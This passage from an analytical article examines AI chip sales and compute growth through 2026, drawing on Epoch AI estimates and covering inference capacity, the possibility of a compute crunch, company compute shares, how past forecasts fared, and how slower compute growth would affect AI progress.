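Efficiency may also increase demand for chips, an effect called the Jevons paradox after the economist who described it for coal in the 19th century. If each chip produces twice as many tokens, AI companies need 50% more chips when customers respond by using three times as many tokens, but 25% fewer when customers use only 1.5 times as many. More efficient software raises useful output in both cases, but it does not itself change the number of chips or their total in H100-equivalents.

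Bitcoin allows almost no gain of this kind, because its rules fix the calculation and nobody knows how to avoid the guessing. A shortcut called AsicBoost reuses part of the work from one guess to the next, but it saves only about 20%, and miners can't repeat that saving every year. Even a much better shortcut would raise miners' total income only until the difficulty adjusted.

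## Whether AI compute growth has begun to slow, and forecasts to 2030

AI compute was still growing exponentially in late 2026, but more slowly than in 2023. Almost all the evidence comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, and their errors are large enough to hide a modest change in growth.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, but not how many chips of each model it sold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates those numbers by splitting the revenue among the models, using management's comments, and dividing each part by an estimated price. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI attributes $23.3 billion to the B300. At an estimated $43,000 each, that is about 541,000 chips, or 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

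Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The revenue split attributes about $126 billion to the same chips, which would be 5 million chips at that price. Rounding and revenue from complete servers may explain much of the gap. Epoch AI's published quarterly estimates add up to 4.3 million, so they are probably close to the actual number.

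Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so You et al. estimate the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. You et al. attribute $13 billion of that to custom accelerators, including about $12 billion from Google. They estimate the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of making it. With a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

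Epoch AI's estimates were weakest for Amazon. It knew of two data centers with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in total, guessed that these were half of Amazon's stock, and estimated 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon then disclosed its volumes, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a cut to about 1.4 million in March 2026. That is well below the range, so the stated ranges don't cover every mistake. The world total barely changed, because the 1.1 million chips removed equal only about 0.7 million H100-equivalents.

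### Yearly additions since 2022

The table adds up quarterly estimates that Epoch AI made in January 2026. Those estimates covered only part of the last quarter of 2025, so the figure for that quarter, sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, comes from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Year | New compute, all makers (millions of H100-equivalents) | Multiple of the year before | Nvidia and Google only | Multiple of the year before |
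|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | | 0.28 | |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 2.9 |

In the first pair of columns, growth in 2024 looks faster than it was because Epoch AI's data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin that year. The 2023 multiple is also too high because the 2022 data leave out Google for most of the year. Counting only Nvidia chips, compute grew 4.1-fold in 2023.

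For Nvidia and Google alone, most of the slowdown happened between 2023 and 2024, and growth in 2025 was almost as fast as in 2024. The two companies sold about 3.1 times as much computing power as a year earlier in each of the first three quarters of 2025, and 2.6 times as much in the fourth. The year-earlier figure for the fourth quarter was higher because the first Blackwell chips, equivalent to half a million H100s, had already arrived in late 2024.

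An exponential trend fitted to the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025 gives growth of 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI, whose fit also includes sales from 2026, gets about 2.5-fold. The newer sales therefore lowered the trend only slightly, if at all, since revisions to the older estimates could also explain the difference.

### More chips or more powerful ones

Nvidia's growth has alternated between selling more chips and selling better ones.

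| Nvidia's AI chips | Number of chips | Power per chip | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 1.7× | 2.4× | 4.1× |
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.0× | 1.0× | 3.0× |
| First nine months of 2024 to the same months of 2025 | 1.25× | 2.3× | 2.9× |

In 2023 the H100 replaced the A100, which had about a third of its computing power. In 2024 Nvidia was still selling mostly H100s, so nearly all the growth came from making three times as many chips. The first Blackwells raised the average computing power per chip that year, but the slower H20s made for China lowered it. Blackwell took over in 2025, and the number of Nvidia chips grew by only a quarter in nine months. Across all makers, the number of chips rose 1.3-fold over the same period and computing power per chip rose 2.2-fold.

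Sales of Google's TPUs show how uneven the growth can be. Google bought about 0.98 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Broadcom shipped about 1 million in the second quarter of 2026. Sales had been flat for half a year, which on its own would have suggested that cumulative compute was growing linearly. Broadcom then shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates that this was roughly 800,000 chips, compared with 781,000 a year earlier, but with 2.5 times the total computing power.

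The newer TPUs are also more expensive. Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7 and $4,100 for the older v6e, according to estimates by You and colleagues. That is about $5,100 per H100-equivalent for the new chip and $4,400 for the old one. As with Blackwell, part of the gain in computing power per chip came from making the chip bigger.

### Exponential growth in 2026

If growth had turned linear at the end of 2025, all makers together would have kept selling about 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter. Google's purchases rose by a million between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. For the total to stay flat, everyone else's sales would have had to fall by almost a third.

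Nvidia's revenue shows that growth did not become linear. It doubled from $57 billion in the quarter ending October 2025 to $115.8 billion a year later. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* notes that AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, Nvidia's customers got about 2.6 times as much compute for twice the money. Memory became much more expensive in 2026, so the real gain per dollar was probably smaller. But even with no gain, the compute they bought would have doubled in a year, which is much faster than linear growth.

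It will not be clear whether growth has slowed below 2.5-fold a year until Rubin has been on sale for longer. If additions did grow 2.5-fold in 2026, buyers will have added about 35 million H100-equivalents that year, raising the total sold to roughly 55 million.

### Is a compute crunch coming?

A supply of AI compute that more than doubles every year may still fall short if demand grows faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's AI chips could produce and compares that with how much people might want.

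The estimate assumes that all of the roughly 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. They work in racks of 72, and each rack answers many users at once. Its speed depends on whichever is slower, doing the arithmetic or moving data from memory.

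Take a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. The rack also has to read the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters once for every output token, which takes 869 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens however many users share the rack, plus about 0.5 milliseconds per user for data on each conversation. With *B* users, one batch of answers takes

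the larger of 1.5·*B* and 869 + 0.5·*B* milliseconds.

With 100 users, the rack spends most of its time reading parameters and produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, arithmetic and data movement take equally long, and it produces about 667,000. Beyond that, more users make everyone wait longer without increasing the number of tokens per second.

When Epoch AI checked a version of this model against 111 test runs of a closely related Kimi model, it overestimated their speed fivefold on average, though by less in the largest tests. After correcting for this and allowing for a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, Epoch AI estimated about 400,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack. At that rate, all the racks together could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. This falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is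 typical when an AI agent writes code, and to 500 million with 128,000.

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, because total arithmetic speed was growing at that rate and total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing much faster. The number of tokens Google processed rose about tenfold in a year, and the research newsletter Exponential View estimated a similar rise across all providers.

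Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from programmers. Meta's employees used about a million output tokens each per day, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million programmers worldwide who use AI daily each used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

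These ranges are too wide to predict when demand will exceed supply. For requests with 25,000 tokens of input, supply starts at 6 billion tokens and grows 3.4-fold a year. If demand grows tenfold a year, it would overtake supply in about five months starting from 4 billion tokens, or in just over three years starting from 200 million. Both dates would be later if supply included the other 60% of the world's compute, and earlier if some chips were set aside for training.

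The tenfold growth is also a questionable measure of demand. It counts tokens that companies processed, so existing chips must have been able to supply them. Tokens could grow three times as fast as capacity only because companies moved to smaller models, used their chips more efficiently or had chips to spare. Some of the growth may also be in input tokens, which take less compute than output tokens. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models produced the tokens, and that falling prices raised demand over the same period. Apple's $300 figure is a spending limit and doesn't show how much engineers used.

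Later data have also changed the supply estimates. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew faster than the study had assumed, while raw computing power grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6.

The study predicted that a crunch would make tokens from large models more expensive. So far, chip rents have risen steeply, as expected in a crunch, but token prices have mostly fallen. AI companies have absorbed much of the cost of the chip shortage or offset it with more efficient models.

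### How one company can outgrow the world

A company's compute can grow faster than the world's as long as its share of the total can rise. OpenAI is the clearest example because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. From those disclosures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The 90% range for the last figure is 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a separate estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud services.

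The world had 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about 11% to 15% of them. By the higher estimate of the world total, its share was about 8% a year earlier.

Suppose a company multiplies its compute by *a* every year while the world's running stock multiplies by *b*. Its share then multiplies by *a*/*b* a year. To keep this up with a share *s*, it needs a fraction

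*s* · (*a* − 1) / (*b* − 1)

of all the compute added that year. If OpenAI quadruples from 11% while the world triples, it needs 16% of the new chips. By the time it has two-thirds of the stock, it needs all of them. Chip production therefore caps its growth well before its share reaches 100%.

The next table shows how many years a company or group could keep quadrupling its compute before it needed every new chip in the world. The calculation starts from 16 million H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's central estimates for each company. The five developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI.

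| Who quadruples every year | Share at the end of 2025 | World stock triples every year | World stock grows 2.6-fold a year | World adds 13.9 million every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 6.3 years | 3.7 years | 0.7 years |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 4.5 years | 2.5 years | 0.3 years |
| The five developers | 38% | 1.9 years | 0.8 years | Already impossible |

If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, OpenAI's headroom would shrink from 6.3 to 5.3 years in the first case and from 3.7 to 3.0 years in the second. A company can also take over old chips from other users, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. But when capacity grows this fast, old chips make up little of the total.

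The bottom row matters most because these companies compete for the same chips. One of them can keep quadrupling its compute for several years only if the others slow down. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a similar example, in which the top two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they hold about 80% within five years.

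OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's running compute seems to be rising. Outside analysts expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would mean roughly fourfold growth in computing power. With chips taking three months to install, the two would then use about a quarter of the world's running compute, up from 18%. The Anthropic figures are less certain because the main evidence for its 2025 capacity is a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors.

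Once the headroom is gone, a leading company's compute can grow only as fast as the world's total, unless the company persuades suppliers to build more, which would be very expensive. The same article starts from about $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027 and finds that investment would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. Doubling alone would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI projected in June that the five largest cloud companies' investment would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

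### Forecasts and how they have done

Forecasts of AI compute differ in what they count as well as in what they expect to limit it.

| Forecast | Date | What it predicts | Main limit assumed | Implied growth per year | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 | August 2024 | Training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible by 2030 | Electric power | About 4-fold | Still possible |
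| Dean | April 2025 | 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027 | Packaging and memory | 2.3-fold | Growth faster than predicted |
| Epoch AI's forecast from lead times | 2025 | OpenAI's compute worth $1 trillion around 2035 | Time to build | 1.5-fold | OpenAI growing much faster |
| Patel | March 2026 | At most 200 gigawatts of AI chips made in 2030 | EUV tools | At most about 1.8-fold | Too early |
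| *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* | May 2026 | World compute in 2026 | Spending | 2- to 3-fold | Probably right |
| Epoch AI on the compute crunch | May 2026 | Capacity to run a fixed model through 2032 | None | 3.4-fold | Too early |

The 2024 study dealt with single training runs, not the world's total compute. Our World in Data lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the largest run with a known estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take a 213-fold increase, or about 3.5-fold a year, which is slower than the 4.3-fold annual growth since 2010. The actual record may already be higher, because many of the newest leading models have no estimate.

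Dean forecasts that AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. These figures nearly agree. Over those 2.75 years, growth of 2.25-fold a year would turn 10 million into 93 million, and reaching 100 million would take 2.31-fold a year. Dean's forecast growth rate rises over the period, from 2.1-fold in 2025 to 2.5-fold in 2027.

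Dean predicted 18 million for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million. The forecast was close partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's series adds up to 6.9 million, and Dean expected the total to roughly double during 2025, but it tripled. Dean predicted 40 million for the end of 2026. If additions have grown 2.5-fold, total sales passed that level by about September, although a 20% error in the estimates would be enough to change this conclusion.

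Dean's forecast was less accurate about the bottleneck. Dean considered wafer production "very unlikely" to limit the supply of AI chips before 2028, because AI used so little of it in 2023. By January 2026, TSMC was calling its wafers the main bottleneck. Dean also expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centers in 2026, but actual spending was approaching $1 trillion a year. This extra spending led buyers to reach the wafer limit sooner.

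The May 2026 forecast of 2- to 3-fold growth combined a 30% gain in computing per dollar with a 70% rise in spending. Epoch AI has since reported 2.6-fold growth, which is within that range, though this tests the forecast over only seven months.

None of the newer forecasts gives a total for 2030, but extending the assumptions produces widely different totals. The calculation starts with 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and additions of 35 million that year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total reaches about 2.3 billion by the end of 2030. Under Dean's assumptions, additions grow 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold annually once wafers become scarce, and the total reaches about 860 million. If additions stay at 35 million a year, it reaches 195 million.

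Patel's estimate of EUV capacity makes the highest path hard to believe. That path would require 1.4 billion H100-equivalents of new chips in 2030 alone, but all the world's EUV tools could supply only about 420 million if they all made Rubins. The path based on Dean's assumptions needs about 375 million in 2030, which is feasible if chips improve enough that some of the tools can be used for other products.

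### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Forecasters who extend recent trends in AI ability assume, often without saying so, that compute will keep growing at its recent pace. The effect of a slowdown on AI progress depends mainly on whether algorithms would keep improving as fast with fewer new chips.

If training compute has grown 4.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the effective compute behind new models has grown about 26-fold a year. If growth in training compute fell to 1.7-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow about 10-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at 71% of its former pace, so an advance that would have taken three years would take 4.2.

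Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make the opposite assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In their model, researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, so algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows, and the growth of task length is proportional to the growth of compute. Some milestones then arrive years later than they would if the trend continued. In the same example, progress would fall to 36% of its former pace, and the three-year advance would take more than eight years.

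The truth is probably between the two. Researchers can find some improvements through small experiments or by studying existing AI models, but they need large runs to check whether a method works at full scale. The model also assumes that AI systems won't speed up research enough to make up for scarce chips, which is a much stronger assumption in late 2026 than it would have been a few years earlier.

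A slowdown in chip production would also take time to affect the leading models. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* predicts no sudden "wall", because the stock of compute would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and companies can keep training new models with the compute they have. They can also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between the two, so using all of it for research would double its research compute. That equals only six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate, and OpenAI would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.
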